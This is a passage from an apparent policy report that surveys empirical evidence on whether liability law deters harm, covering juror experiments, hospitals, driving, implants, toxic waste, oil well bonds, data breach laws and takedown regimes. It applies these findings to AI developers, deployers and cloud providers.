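Experiments on AI liability provide more evidence about whom people blame than about how much care companies take. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors and registered their research questions in advance. Each juror considered two of four accidents involving generative AI. One was a fake kidnapping scam that used a voice cloned from the victim's family videos, and another was a data loss.

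Jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system can't legally be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again without it. Finally, jurors learned how their percentages would translate into damages and had another chance to change the percentages.

In the first round, 36% of jurors gave the AI system some of the blame. When they could no longer do so, they moved some of that blame to the victim or the user, rather than all of it to the deployer, in between 27% and 73% of these cases, depending on how the researchers measured it. Jurors rarely changed their percentages after learning the financial consequences, even when a small change would have cost the victim the entire award.

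This matters for deterrence because a deployer that expects juries to blame somebody else expects to pay less. Suppose a juror considering a $100,000 injury initially puts 50% of the fault on the deployer, 20% on the user, 10% on the victim and 20% on the AI system. If the juror then shifts the AI system's whole share to the deployer, and each defendant pays only for its own fault, the deployer owes $70,000. If the juror splits that share equally between the user and the victim, the deployer owes $50,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim could collect up to $80,000 from the deployer in the second case, because only the victim's own 20% is deducted from the award. Nguyen and colleagues suggest using that rule against people and companies that deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care.

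Their experiment includes no cloud provider, and they leave developers and deployers to divide liability by contract. The experiment also measures individuals' verdicts, while real jurors deliberate together after hearing from lawyers on both sides.

### From students to companies

Laboratory evidence is more useful for rejecting the economic model than for confirming it. In most of these experiments, participants knew the odds of an accident, the court never made a mistake and payment followed within the hour. If people ignored liability even under these conditions, there would be strong reason to doubt the model, a point McAdams makes about economic theories in general. The Jena students did respond to liability, so the basic mechanism can work. The experiments don't show whether it still works when litigation takes years and nobody can measure the risks of the AI model involved.

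Arlen and Talley (2008), in *Experimental Law and Economics*, urge "tremendous caution" in turning experimental results into policy. They argue that people make decisions differently in different settings, so a result from one setting may not hold in another. An AI company is a very different setting from an experiment with students. One team might want to delay a release for more testing while another worries about a competitor's launch, and an insurer may have agreed to pay part of any judgment. The company's lawyers and accountants can correct some of the errors that students make with small probabilities, and they can find responses that were not available to the students, such as moving the risky activity to a subsidiary with few assets.

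### What firms say about liability

Surveys gather evidence from real companies but rely on what those companies say. In *European enterprise survey on the use of technologies based on artificial intelligence*, a study for the European Commission, Kazakova, Dunne and colleagues (2020) asked businesses what stood in the way of using AI. The research company Ipsos interviewed 9,640 enterprises by telephone in the EU, Norway, Iceland and the UK. The European Commission reports that 33% considered "liability for potential damages" a major external challenge. The same share named data standardisation and 29% named regulatory obstacles, while 49% had trouble with the cost of adapting their operations.

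The answer is hard to interpret, despite the large sample. A business might worry that it will have to pay when AI injures a customer, or that its supplier won't pay when AI damages the business itself. More liability for developers could reduce the second worry. The interviews also took place before ChatGPT existed, when few businesses could have imagined AI agents that might, for example, cancel other people's hotel bookings. Legal uncertainty was still among the main barriers in Eurostat data for 2025, along with data privacy and a lack of technical expertise, according to Euronews (2026). But legal uncertainty covers much more than liability, including how to comply with data protection law.

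In the economic model's terms, both surveys are about activity levels. They suggest that some potential deployers use less AI because of legal risk, which may prevent accidents or only delay useful products. They don't show whether the businesses that went ahead checked the AI's output more carefully, or whether any developer tested its model for longer.

Few surveys have examined how liability affects the safety decisions of AI developers and cloud providers. Researchers would need to ask release managers, security staff and company lawyers about particular decisions, such as whether legal risk had ever delayed a launch or led a cloud provider to check a customer's identity. Even then, respondents might be reluctant to admit that fear of a lawsuit had stopped them from running a test or keeping a log.

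## What liability changes did to safety in medicine, driving, products and pollution

Surveys record what companies say about liability, so to see how people and companies respond to it, economists look for natural experiments, in which the law treats otherwise similar people differently. They usually compare trends. If injuries rise by 10% in states that weaken liability and by 4% in states that don't, the 6-point difference is the estimated effect of the law. This assumes that injuries would have followed the same trend in both groups without the change, which researchers can rarely be sure of. A Jotwell reviewer calls the answer to whether tort law deters "maddeningly inconclusive" after four decades of work, though some newer studies have better designs.

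### Hospitals

Active-duty US service members can't sue for malpractice over care they receive at a military hospital. Their dependents and military retirees can, and so can anyone who gets care at a civilian hospital under contract with the military. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) used these differences to estimate how much care doctors provide only because they fear lawsuits.

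Soldiers tend to be healthier than other patients, and base hospitals differ from civilian ones, so neither comparison alone can isolate the effect of immunity. Frakes and Gruber therefore combined them. In an invented example, a stay costs $9,000 on base and $10,000 off base for a soldier, and $9,500 and $10,000 for other patients. Base hospitals are $500 cheaper even for patients who can sue, so immunity accounts for only the other $500 of the soldiers' $1,000 saving. As a second test, Frakes and Gruber studied closures of base hospitals, which moved many soldiers to places where they could sue.

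*Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that both methods gave the same result for inpatients. Immunity reduced spending by about 5%, and patients who couldn't sue had 22% less diagnostic testing. Deaths and readmissions were no higher. The records covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013, but Frakes and Gruber call their evidence "suggestive". Military doctors are more likely than others to be salaried, which may change how they respond to the threat of a lawsuit.

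So doctors do respond to liability, and some of their responses have no visible benefit for patients, much like the defensive paperwork in the four-option example.

Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found a safety benefit from liability that the military study didn't. Hospitals had more preventable injuries after states capped non-economic damages, which cover losses such as pain and suffering. According to its abstract in Public Citizen's *The relationship between medical-malpractice caps, patient safety, and tort law*, an early version compared five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 with states that did not. It measured safety with a federal health agency's indicators, which count specific adverse events in hospital, such as a surgical instrument left inside a patient. Medical Xpress (2022) reports an estimated 16% increase in such events, citing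 "the most detailed research" on caps.

One study found that a cap on damages injured patients, while the other found no such harm even from complete immunity, partly because the two measured different things. Suppose that 1,000 of every 100,000 patients suffer a preventable injury, 50 of them die from it, and 2,000 patients die in all. A 16% increase in injuries would injure another 160 people and kill eight of them, raising the death rate by only 0.4%, which would be very hard to detect. According to Relias Media, which publishes for hospital managers, Black's own research found that injuries rise after malpractice reforms but deaths do not, which fits this explanation.

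The number of patients each legal change covers may also explain part of the gap. A base hospital has to control infections for all its patients, and it still has a legal reason to do so because soldiers' families can sue. Immunity from soldiers' lawsuits can therefore affect decisions about individual patients, such as whether to order a scan, but probably not precautions that protect the whole building. A state's damage cap applies to every patient, so it could weaken both individual care and building-wide precautions.

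The main weakness of Zabinski and Black's result is that it comes from only five states, where something else may have changed at the same time, such as how hospitals record complications. Their finding also differs in emphasis from *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, which used hospital data from 1979 to 2005 and found that liability plays "at most a modest role" in the quality of care. The two findings could both be right if liability has a modest effect on average but a larger one on certain avoidable errors.

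### Driving

No-fault insurance limits drivers' liability. After a crash, each driver claims from their own insurer and has less right to sue whoever caused it. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws in Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) compares the 50 US states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, when many states adopted no-fault laws, compulsory insurance or both. It estimates that the reduced liability under no-fault laws raised traffic deaths by about 6%.

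NBER's *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities*, which summarises the same working paper, puts the increase at about 10%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. It suggests that drivers may have driven faster or after drinking, kept older cars without airbags, or driven more. Driving more is a change in activity level and the others are changes in care, but a count of deaths can't distinguish between the two.

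The study's main weakness is that states chose whether and when to adopt these laws. A state that moved to no-fault may have differed from its neighbours in road building or in how it policed drunk driving. Some states also adopted compulsory insurance, which Cohen and Dehejia found increased deaths too, so the effects of the two laws are harder to separate. The increase in deaths from insurance is an example of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss.

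If the estimate is right, it is impressive, because careless drivers risk dying in a crash and so have a strong reason to be careful under any law. The managers of an AI company are seldom in physical danger from its products. Liability may therefore do more to make them careful, although they also have the company's reputation to consider.

### Medical implants and their suppliers

Cloud providers are involved only indirectly in most AI accidents, so the nearest comparison is with companies that supply materials for someone else's product. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2022) studied a sudden increase in liability risk for US companies that supplied polymers to makers of medical implants. They compared trends in affected and unaffected fields. Innovation in implants dropped sharply, even though the increased risk fell on the suppliers. Polymer patenting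 did not change significantly.

A likely explanation is that suppliers kept developing polymers for their other customers but became reluctant to sell to implant makers, or wanted more money for the risk. The patent results are consistent with this, but they don't confirm it or show how many suppliers withdrew, because a chemical company can stop selling to one industry without inventing any less.

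A cloud provider could respond in the same way by refusing customers whose work looked risky. It would be less likely to refuse a leading developer that had promised to spend tens of billions of dollars with it. The refusals would then fall on start-ups and university researchers, who bring in little revenue and may be no more dangerous than the large developers. However, a polymer supplier could do little to make an implant safer except refuse to sell, whereas a cloud provider can take precautions such as identity checks. If its liability depended on whether it took those precautions, it would have a way to stay in the market.

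Galasso and Luo later studied lawsuits against the device makers themselves in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, matching lawsuits with new products at leading medical device companies. After lawsuits, companies introduced fewer new devices in the affected category, even if they had not been sued. The decline did not spread to other kinds of device, and the companies did not patent less. They may have kept inventing but become more selective about what they sold. If AI followed the same pattern, lawsuits over companion chatbots would slow the release of new companion chatbots but not of coding agents.

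Neither study measured injuries, so they don't show whether the missing implants would have harmed patients or saved lives.

### Parent companies and toxic waste

American law on toxic waste provides a test of what happens when a rich company escapes responsibility for a poorer one it controls. The Superfund law of 1980 makes the owners and operators of polluted sites pay to clean them up. Many sites belong to subsidiaries that can't afford the bill, which averages $43 million for the most serious sites. Until 1998, federal appeals courts disagreed about when the parent company had to pay instead. Some held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or had the power to. Others protected the parent unless someone had abused the corporate form, for example through fraud.

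In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests for holding parent companies liable. A parent could now appoint a subsidiary's directors and approve its budget without becoming liable as an operator, as long as it did not run the polluting plant itself. The ruling changed the law for parents in only about half the country, because the protective rule already applied elsewhere.

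*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) compared plants in the two areas from 1994 to 2003, using emissions that companies report to the Environmental Protection Agency. Many parent companies owned plants in both areas, which allowed comparisons between plants that had the same owner and used the same chemicals. After the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection released about 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others. For subsidiaries of publicly traded companies, the increase was about 17%.

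Output and employment hardly changed, so higher production does not explain the increase in pollution. The plants made 15–17% fewer production changes to reduce pollution, such as modifying equipment. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries with weak finances, as the judgment-proof model predicts, because the parent's protection matters much less when a subsidiary can pay for its own clean-up.

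Several checks support the result. Emissions in the two areas followed similar trends before 1998, and they did not rise afterwards at plants without a parent company. Removing any one court's region did not change the conclusion. Investors also seem to have valued the protection, because shares in the most affected parent companies gained about 1% relative to others around the oral arguments.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Companies report their own emissions, and nearly 85% of the records show no release into the ground, so the average depends heavily on a minority of plants. The agency may also have pursued weak subsidiaries less often after the ruling because it had less chance of recovering money. In that case the estimate reflects weaker enforcement as well as the loss of parent liability.

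For AI, the closest parallel is a large technology company that develops risky agents through a thinly funded subsidiary. An ordinary cloud provider has less influence over its customers than a parent has over a subsidiary, since it can't appoint their directors. Making liability depend on direct involvement, as *Bestfoods* did, is dangerous because it gives providers a reason to supervise their customers less closely.

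### Oil companies that had to post bonds

Texas provides a test of the opposite change, a law that made it harder for oil companies to escape liability. When a well stops producing, its operator is supposed to plug it so that it doesn't contaminate groundwater or leak methane. An operator that goes bankrupt may leave the state with an "orphan" well. Four fifths of the operators active in Texas between 1996 and 2002 had annual revenue below about $1 million, while the largest took in $2.3 billion.

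A 2001 law required all operators to post a bond, which works like insurance for damage that the operator can't pay for. Insurers set the premium based on an operator's finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Each operator had to comply when it renewed its annual licence, in a month assigned by the state between March 2002 and February 2003. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used this schedule to study the law's effects, comparing operators that had already posted a bond with similar ones that hadn't yet reached their renewal date.

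Among the smallest 80% of companies, posting a bond reduced output by about 5%. Renewing a licence had no such effect in the years before or after. Many companies chose to leave the industry, including 28% of the smallest fifth in the year the law took effect, up from 17% the year before. The exit rate among the largest fifth stayed at 7%.

Environmental outcomes improved. Boomhower's online appendix shows that the number of wells orphaned by departing companies fell from about 16 a month to about three. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 24%, and blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well) by 69%. Small companies accounted for the drop in violations. Large companies already had enough to lose before the law, so the judgment-proof model predicts little change in their behaviour, and there was little or none.

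The evidence on violations and blowouts is weaker than the evidence on output because it relies mainly on comparing Texas before and after the law. Boomhower checked the state's other rule changes in 2001 and 2002 and found them mostly procedural. With Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated fall in blowouts shrinks to 51%, and the margin of error is so wide that the true figure could be anywhere from 5% to more than 90%. Boomhower had only state totals for blowouts, so it is unclear whether small companies were responsible for the improvement.

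Better practices explain only part of the gain. Safety also improved because the small companies with the worst records left and larger companies with better records took over most of the production. Compulsory insurance for AI might likewise lead some developers and deployers to test more and force out others that couldn't find affordable coverage. Those exits would be a good result if the companies that left had caused most of the harm, but they would also concentrate the industry.

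The Texas law did not solve the problem of abandoned wells. An operator with 100 wells has to post a $250,000 bond, or $2,500 a well, while plugging one typically costs $20,000 to $40,000, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift*. ProPublica reports that Texas holds $565 million in bonds, enough to cover about 1.5% of the projected clean-up cost of $37.9 billion.

Large companies can also sell old wells to buyers with little money. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) examined hundreds of thousands of wells in four states. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) explains that five years after a sale, wells that had stopped producing were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged than wells that had not changed hands. The gap was about 9 points when a large company sold to a small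 one. Some of these sales may be efficient, because small companies often have lower running costs and can keep a poor well going for longer. Buyers may also end up with wells that are more expensive to plug, which would explain some of the gap even if no one was trying to avoid liability.

### Effects on harm, cost and innovation

A dash means that the main results don't cover the outcome.

| Study | Change in liability | Harm | Cost and output | Innovation |
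|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frakes and Gruber | Removed for soldiers treated on base | No measurable increase | Inpatient spending 5% lower, diagnostic testing 22% lower | — |
| Zabinski and Black | Reduced by caps on damages | More preventable hospital injuries, perhaps 16% | — | — |
| Cohen and Dehejia | Reduced by no-fault laws | About 6% more traffic deaths | — | — |
| Galasso and Luo, on implants | Increased for polymer suppliers | — | — | Large fall for implants, no significant change for polymers |
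| Galasso and Luo, on device lawsuits | Lawsuits against device makers | — | — | Fewer new products in the affected categories, no fall in patenting |
| Akey and Appel | Reduced for parent companies | 5–9% more toxic waste released into the ground | 15–17% fewer process changes to cut pollution, no change in output | — |
| Boomhower | Made harder to escape by compulsory bonds | 24% fewer violations, 51–69% fewer blowouts | Small companies' output 5% lower, more closures | — |

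### How well the results apply to AI

Most of these experiments reduced liability where courts had imposed it for years. With AI, the question is what would happen if courts or legislatures added liability while companies were still working out their safety practices. The effect of removing liability may not predict the effect of adding it. A hospital that has already bought safer equipment may keep using it after a cap on damages takes effect, but a developer facing liability for the first time would have to decide whether to invest in safety at all.

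The results are easiest to apply to harms that happen often. A hospital or car insurer sees enough claims to learn which precautions save money. Developers and deployers could learn similarly from bad chatbot advice or coding agents that delete customers' files, but trillion-dollar disasters are too rare to learn from this way. Superfund clean-ups are somewhat closer to such disasters, since they are expensive and can come decades after the pollution. The response to *Bestfoods* suggests that companies do take such distant costs into account. But those companies knew what a clean-up involved and roughly what it cost, and nobody knows what an AI catastrophe would involve or cost.

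In all the experiments, somebody can usually trace the harm to its source. A crash involves identifiable drivers, a hospital has patient records, and Texas licenses every oil operator. Victims of an attack by an AI agent may have no such records unless a cloud provider has kept logs, so liability could deter much less than the figures in the table suggest.

Doctors and drivers have a fairly good idea of what reasonable care requires, but the threat of lawsuits still led military doctors to order many more tests without measurably better outcomes. AI developers have fewer agreed standards, so they might spend even more on precautions that mainly look good in court. The hospital studies may be a better guide to cloud providers that only rent out processors, because courts can judge their precautions more easily.

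The largest developers and cloud providers, like the big oil companies, can pay for the harm from ordinary accidents, so compulsory insurance would probably change little about how they behave. Insurance requirements could make more difference to small deployers and small companies that rent out processors, which are more like the small operators that Boomhower found most responsive. In a catastrophe, even the largest companies would be like those small operators, because the damage could exceed what they can pay. The Texas bonds also suggest that the amount of cover matters as much as the requirement to have it.

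A rich AI developer that expected liability from an old model could license it to a company with almost no assets, much as an oil company sells off a failing well. The cloud provider might then be the only solvent company still involved with the model. None of these experiments measured whether holding such a provider liable leads it to supervise its customers better. The closest evidence is Galasso and Luo's study of polymer suppliers, whose customers' innovation fell sharply.

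## Evidence from data security law and the liability of online intermediaries

Cloud providers, companies that store personal data carelessly, and websites that publish whatever their users post can all supply the means for someone else's wrongdoing. Lawmakers have spent more than two decades trying to make the data-storing companies and websites more careful, and the results are more relevant to cloud providers than the evidence on polymers or oil wells.

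### Breach notification and identity theft

California passed the first American breach notification law in 2002, and every state now has one. If a criminal steals personal data from a company, the company has to tell the people concerned. It must then pay for letters and call centres, and it may face bad publicity and lawsuits. A cloud provider or other business that only stores data for another company usually has to tell that company, which then tells its customers.

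In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) estimate that state disclosure laws reduced identity theft by 6.1%. They compared trends in thefts reported to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009 in states that had and hadn't passed such a law. A working-paper version puts the reduction at 5.7%, with a margin of error from 1.7% to 9.8%. In that version, they also found no sign that states with more identity theft passed laws sooner, which makes the comparison more credible.

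The paper describes the result as a fall in identity theft caused by data breaches, but its figures cover all identity theft, including theft that starts with a stolen wallet. If breaches cause about a third of identity theft, a 6% fall in the total means that breach-related theft fell by around 17%.

This could have happened without any company improving its security, because people who know about a breach can freeze their credit or close an account, though few seem to do so. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected took up free credit monitoring. But companies also had little to fear from a breach. The retailer TJ Maxx reported costs of $178 million for a breach of more than 47 million customer records, or less than $4 a record, and its profits were rising strongly a year later. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) found no loss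 of revenue at 302 stores of an American retailer after it disclosed a breach, so the threat to a company's reputation may be weak too.

State data breach notification laws differ, so researchers can compare their provisions. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) compares each state that has a given provision with a weighted mix of states that lack it.

| Provision | Average change in identity theft reports |
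|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify customers | −5.6% |
| Duty to notify a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Duty to notify credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Fixed time limit for notification | −9.3% |
| Customers' right to sue | −3.4% |
| Notification required if encrypted data and the key are both stolen | −11.5% |
| Notification required even if the company thinks the risk is low | +4.9% |

The right to sue is the provision closest to ordinary liability, and it has the smallest benefit. Romanosky and colleagues also found that stricter laws, including those with a right to sue, worked no better than weaker ones, but the effects varied a lot between states. The last row is hard to explain. People who receive too many letters might start ignoring them, but that should make the extra notices useless rather than harmful. This odd result is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact figures for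 the other provisions.

*Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Greenwood and Vaaler, 2023) found that these laws reduced neither the number nor the size of breaches. Other researchers using similar comparisons have found fewer breaches under them. Breach counts are a poor measure of security because notification laws also lead companies to disclose incidents they would previously have kept quiet, which could hide a real improvement.

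### Security software and security staff

Data on what companies did are more informative. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?*, Murciano-Goroff (2019) examined the web servers of 213,810 companies. A web server's software version is normally visible to the public, so anyone can see whether a company has installed the latest security fixes. Companies with older software were more likely to suffer a breach.

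After California passed its law, companies based there ran software about 2% newer than they otherwise would have, a small difference of roughly ten days. The effect was strongest among larger companies. The true effect may be bigger, since the law also covered companies elsewhere with Californian customers, and the comparison group included them.

British companies seem to have responded much more strongly to the threat of fines. In 2015 the UK stopped requiring its data protection regulator to prove substantial damage or distress before imposing certain fines. In 2018 it raised the maximum fine from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *(Under) Investment in Cyber Skills and Data Protection Enforcement* (Koutroumpis, Ravasan and Tarannum, 2023) compared industries that the regulator often pursued with those it rarely pursued. In the first group, the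 share of job advertisements asking for cybersecurity skills rose by 26% after the first change and by up to 52% after the second, relative to the other industries.

Only companies that relied heavily on data responded clearly, and those with plenty of cash responded more. Koutroumpis and colleagues think cash made it easier to hire, but the judgment-proof problem would produce the same pattern. One downside was that up to 12% fewer new companies entered the exposed industries and up to 13% more companies left.

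This is the best evidence that tougher enforcement leads companies to spend more on security. However, job advertisements for security engineers don't show whether a company's systems are secure, and the 2018 law imposed many new duties besides the higher fines. The evidence also concerns an accountability duty that a regulator enforces, so it doesn't show that lawsuits by victims would have the same effect.

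Some companies saved money to pay for breaches, in addition to or instead of trying to prevent them. *Mandatory Data Breach Disclosure and Insider Trading* reports that American companies facing stricter notification laws or a higher risk of a breach invested more in security. *Data breaches and corporate liquidity management* finds that companies also held more cash after the laws passed. Extra cash helps a company compensate victims but doesn't prevent breaches.

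### Which breaches lead to lawsuits

*Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation* (Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti, 2014) examines more than 230 federal lawsuits filed between 2000 and 2010. According to Experian's summary of the research, *Case closed 8 things you didn’t know about data breach litigation*, only about 4% of reported breaches led to a federal lawsuit.

The odds of a lawsuit over a data breach were 3.5 times higher when people had lost money. For example, if a breach without financial losses had a 3% chance of leading to a lawsuit, one with losses would have about a 10% chance. Defendants were also 30% more likely to settle if the plaintiffs alleged a financial loss or if the court had let them sue as a group. The law professor Daniel Solove complains on TeachPrivacy that courts often see no harm when a company merely loses people's data.

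In the four-option example, a developer spends nothing on safety if fewer than a third of harms end in payment, whichever liability rule applies. At 4%, it would have almost no reason to take care. However, the share of total harm that companies pay for must be higher than 4%, because the most damaging breaches are the most likely to end up in court.

The odds of a lawsuit were six times lower when the company offered free credit monitoring. Companies that make the offer may differ in other ways, such as how well they treat angry customers. But if the offer itself prevents lawsuits, companies have a cheap way to limit their liability after a breach and less reason to prevent one. An AI developer might similarly offer refunds and free support to customers whose files its agent deleted. The hotel in the earlier example might not receive either, because it isn't a customer.

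### The exemption for encrypted data

Many states exempt companies from notifying customers of a breach if the stolen data was encrypted, and so unreadable without a key. In some states, the exemption applied even if the thief had the key. These exemptions are a safe harbour for encryption in particular, and *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (Miller and Tucker, 2011) examines what happened when hospitals adopted it.

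Miller and Tucker followed 4,325 American hospitals from 2005 to 2008. An annual survey recorded whether each hospital used encryption software, and volunteers at the Open Security Foundation collected reports of breaches from the news and public records requests. In an average year, 1.9% of hospitals had a publicised breach. Hospitals with encryption had more breaches. After adjusting for size, finances and other computer systems, Miller and Tucker estimated the difference at 0.4 percentage points, with a margin of error from 0.14 to 0.65.

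Hospitals with more to lose may be more likely to buy encryption, which could explain the association. To address that possibility, Miller and Tucker used the state exemptions for encrypted data, which give hospitals an extra reason to adopt encryption that is unrelated to any one hospital's risk. Using this variation in state law, they still found that encryption was associated with more breaches. They also checked states where the exemption existed but the notification law didn't cover hospitals. Hospitals there were no more likely to adopt encryption, as one would expect if the exemption drove adoption elsewhere.

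The increase came from lost equipment and fraud by insiders, while thefts didn't rise. Miller and Tucker suggest that staff may be more careless with a laptop if they believe its contents are safe, and that managers may pay less attention to who inside the hospital can read patients' files. In 2006, a thief took a laptop from the car of a nurse who worked for Troy Beaumont Hospital, near Detroit. It held the encrypted records of 28,400 patients, but the nurse had kept the username and password with the computer.

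Miller and Tucker present this explanation as speculation. They had no data on staff training or access controls, so their study doesn't show that hospitals cut back on other precautions. Breaches were also rare, with roughly 330 in 17,300 yearly records. A lost laptop does much less damage if nobody can read it, so patients may have been safer overall even though their hospitals lost more equipment. The evidence is firmer that hospitals adopted the precaution the law rewarded and did not have fewer publicised breaches as a result.

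### Safe harbours for a single practice

The economic model gives a reason to expect developers to cut other precautions. In the four-option example, a developer facing strict liability chose plan C, which left a 0.5% chance of harm and cost it $2.5 million on average, including damages. Suppose a legislature now protects from liability any developer that runs a particular test, which costs $500,000 and on its own reduces the chance of harm from 5% to 4%. The developer can save $2 million by running only the test, but harm is then eight times as likely as under plan C.

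Kesari's results suggest one way to limit the damage. The largest fall in identity theft followed laws that required notification when a thief obtained the key as well as the encrypted data. Under those laws, encryption exempted a company from notification only if the key had not been taken too. A safe harbour for testing could similarly lapse if the developer ignored a bad result. This condition would help most when the listed practice covers the main danger, but it wouldn't encourage developers to look for dangers the test wasn't designed to find.

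A few states reward a whole security programme instead. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches if their programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Utah adopted a similar defence in 2021, and Connecticut protects such companies from punitive damages only. A framework covers many precautions, so a company can less easily qualify by taking one and neglecting the rest. Nobody has established whether companies in these states became more secure. The effect may well be small, because protection from lawsuits is worth little to a company that is unlikely to be sued. Safe harbours proposed for AI developers would likewise be worth little until lawsuits became a serious threat.

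### Notice and takedown

Copyright law shows what intermediaries do when they can avoid liability by removing something. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a website that hosts its users' material doesn't owe damages for their copyright infringement if it follows a procedure:

1. The copyright owner sends a notice that identifies the work and the infringing copy.
2. The website promptly removes the copy.
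3. The user may send a counter-notice saying that the removal was a mistake.
4. If the owner doesn't sue, the website restores the material after 10 to 14 business days.

The website must also have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers.

A website has little reason to question a copyright takedown notice. Suppose it earns $20 a year from a user and would expect to lose $5,000 if it left up a copy that turned out to be infringing. Removing the copy is cheaper unless the website is more than 99.6% sure that the complaint is wrong, and having a lawyer check would cost more than the website earns from the user.

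*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests, most of them sent to Google's search engine by automated systems. About 4% of the requests targeted material that plainly wasn't the copyrighted work, and another 28% or so had features that made their validity doubtful. Some of the online services interviewed for the study said they removed material even when they were unsure about a complaint, because they feared losing their protection from liability. Users rarely sent counter-notices to contest removals.

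These percentages don't measure how much lawful material was removed, because a doubtful request may still be valid and Google rejects some of the requests it receives. The interviews are better evidence of the incentive. The businesses they describe had received a specific complaint about a specific file, which is more information than a cloud provider usually has.

### Websites and sex trafficking

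In April 2018, the United States made websites liable for some of what their users do in the sex trade. The law, FOSTA, made it a federal crime to run an online service with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. The law also removed Section 230 immunity from civil claims involving sex trafficking and from some state prosecutions (Reason, 2021). Victims can claim damages if the operator promoted the prostitution of five or more people or recklessly disregarded sex trafficking.

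The law has produced very few cases. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed it after three years. According to passages from GAO's report quoted in Techdirt's *As Everyone Rushes To Change Section 230, New GAO Report Points Out* (2021), federal prosecutors had brought charges under the new criminal provision once, in June 2020, and no victim had received damages. In March 2021, a judge dismissed the one civil claim GAO had found, as Filter reports.

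A law that produces few cases may still have worked, since a perfect deterrent would produce none. Websites did react to this law. Craigslist closed its American personal ads within days of Congress passing the bill, saying it couldn't take the risk without endangering its other services. Most people who used those ads had nothing to do with trafficking. Advocacy groups quoted by the Daily Dot say the law led to widespread removal of speech and made trafficking victims harder to find, but they were campaigning against further changes to Section 230 and give no count of what was removed.

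Other operators left the country. GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021) attributes this to FOSTA and to the federal seizure of Backpage, the largest site in the market. Both happened in the same month, so it is impossible to say how much of the change was due to liability. GAO also found that the moves made it harder to gather evidence, according to The New Republic. The GAO official responsible for the report told Filter that it might be too early to dismiss the law as useless, but there is no good evidence that it reduced trafficking.

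### Renting out chips and hosting models

Copyright and FOSTA both suggest the hypothesis that cloud providers liable for harmful customers will turn away lawful ones too if they can't cheaply identify the harmful ones. In a hypothetical case, a provider earns $5,000 a year from each of 100 small customers, one of whom will cause $1 million of harm. If the provider is liable and can't tell them apart, each customer costs it $10,000 in expected damages, so it refuses all 100. If it could identify the harmful one with a $500 review of each customer, it would pay for the reviews and keep the other 99.

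A provider that only rents out chips is closer to the first case, because it sees little of what its customers run. It also can't respond to complaints as narrowly as a website, which can delete one file and keep the user. A chip provider that receives a complaint about an AI agent may have to suspend everything the customer runs, including work for the customer's innocent clients.

A provider that hosts models can see much more, including the customer's requests, the model's answers and the time and size of each transaction (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020, *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'*). Providers already record some of this for billing. An unusually high rate of face recognition requests, for example, might be a sign of mass surveillance. Without closing the account, the provider could block those requests or ask the customer to explain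 them.

Javadi and colleagues stress that such patterns only hint at misuse, since a busy photo library might send as many requests as a secret police force. They also warn that customers may object to monitoring, and that a provider that monitors could expose itself to more liability, which would again give it a reason not to look for misuse. Providers sometimes avoid the problem by offering fewer services. When Javadi and colleagues wrote, Google didn't sell face recognition as a service because of the potential for abuse, so customers with harmless uses had to go elsewhere.

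Cloud providers would probably refuse small customers, since a leading developer is too valuable to lose. If those customers rented chips abroad, much as operators of sex-trade websites moved their platforms overseas, victims would have to seek logs from a company in another country.

These predictions are based on other kinds of intermediary, and nobody has measured how cloud providers change their treatment of AI customers when their own liability increases. The predictions are strongest for a rule that makes the provider pay whenever a customer does harm. Under a negligence rule, a chip provider that made the expected checks would have less reason to refuse either the 99 lawful customers or the harmful one.

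## Contracts and insurance policies

Cloud providers and AI developers can use liability caps and indemnities to decide in advance much of what they could lose if sued. Most customers accept the published terms, but large ones can negotiate their own deals, which are usually confidential.

### What the published terms cover

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells its cloud services "as is", without promising that they will be free of errors. Under the agreement that AWS (2026) updated on 1 June, a customer can recover at most what it paid for the services involved over the previous 12 months, and nothing for lost profits.

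ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reports the same cap in Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which date from June 2025 and had not changed by late October 2026. It also reports the cap in OpenAI's current business agreement, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Consumers face a similar limit. Under OpenAI's consumer terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a subscriber who pays $20 a month could claim little more than $240, unless the law overrides the cap.

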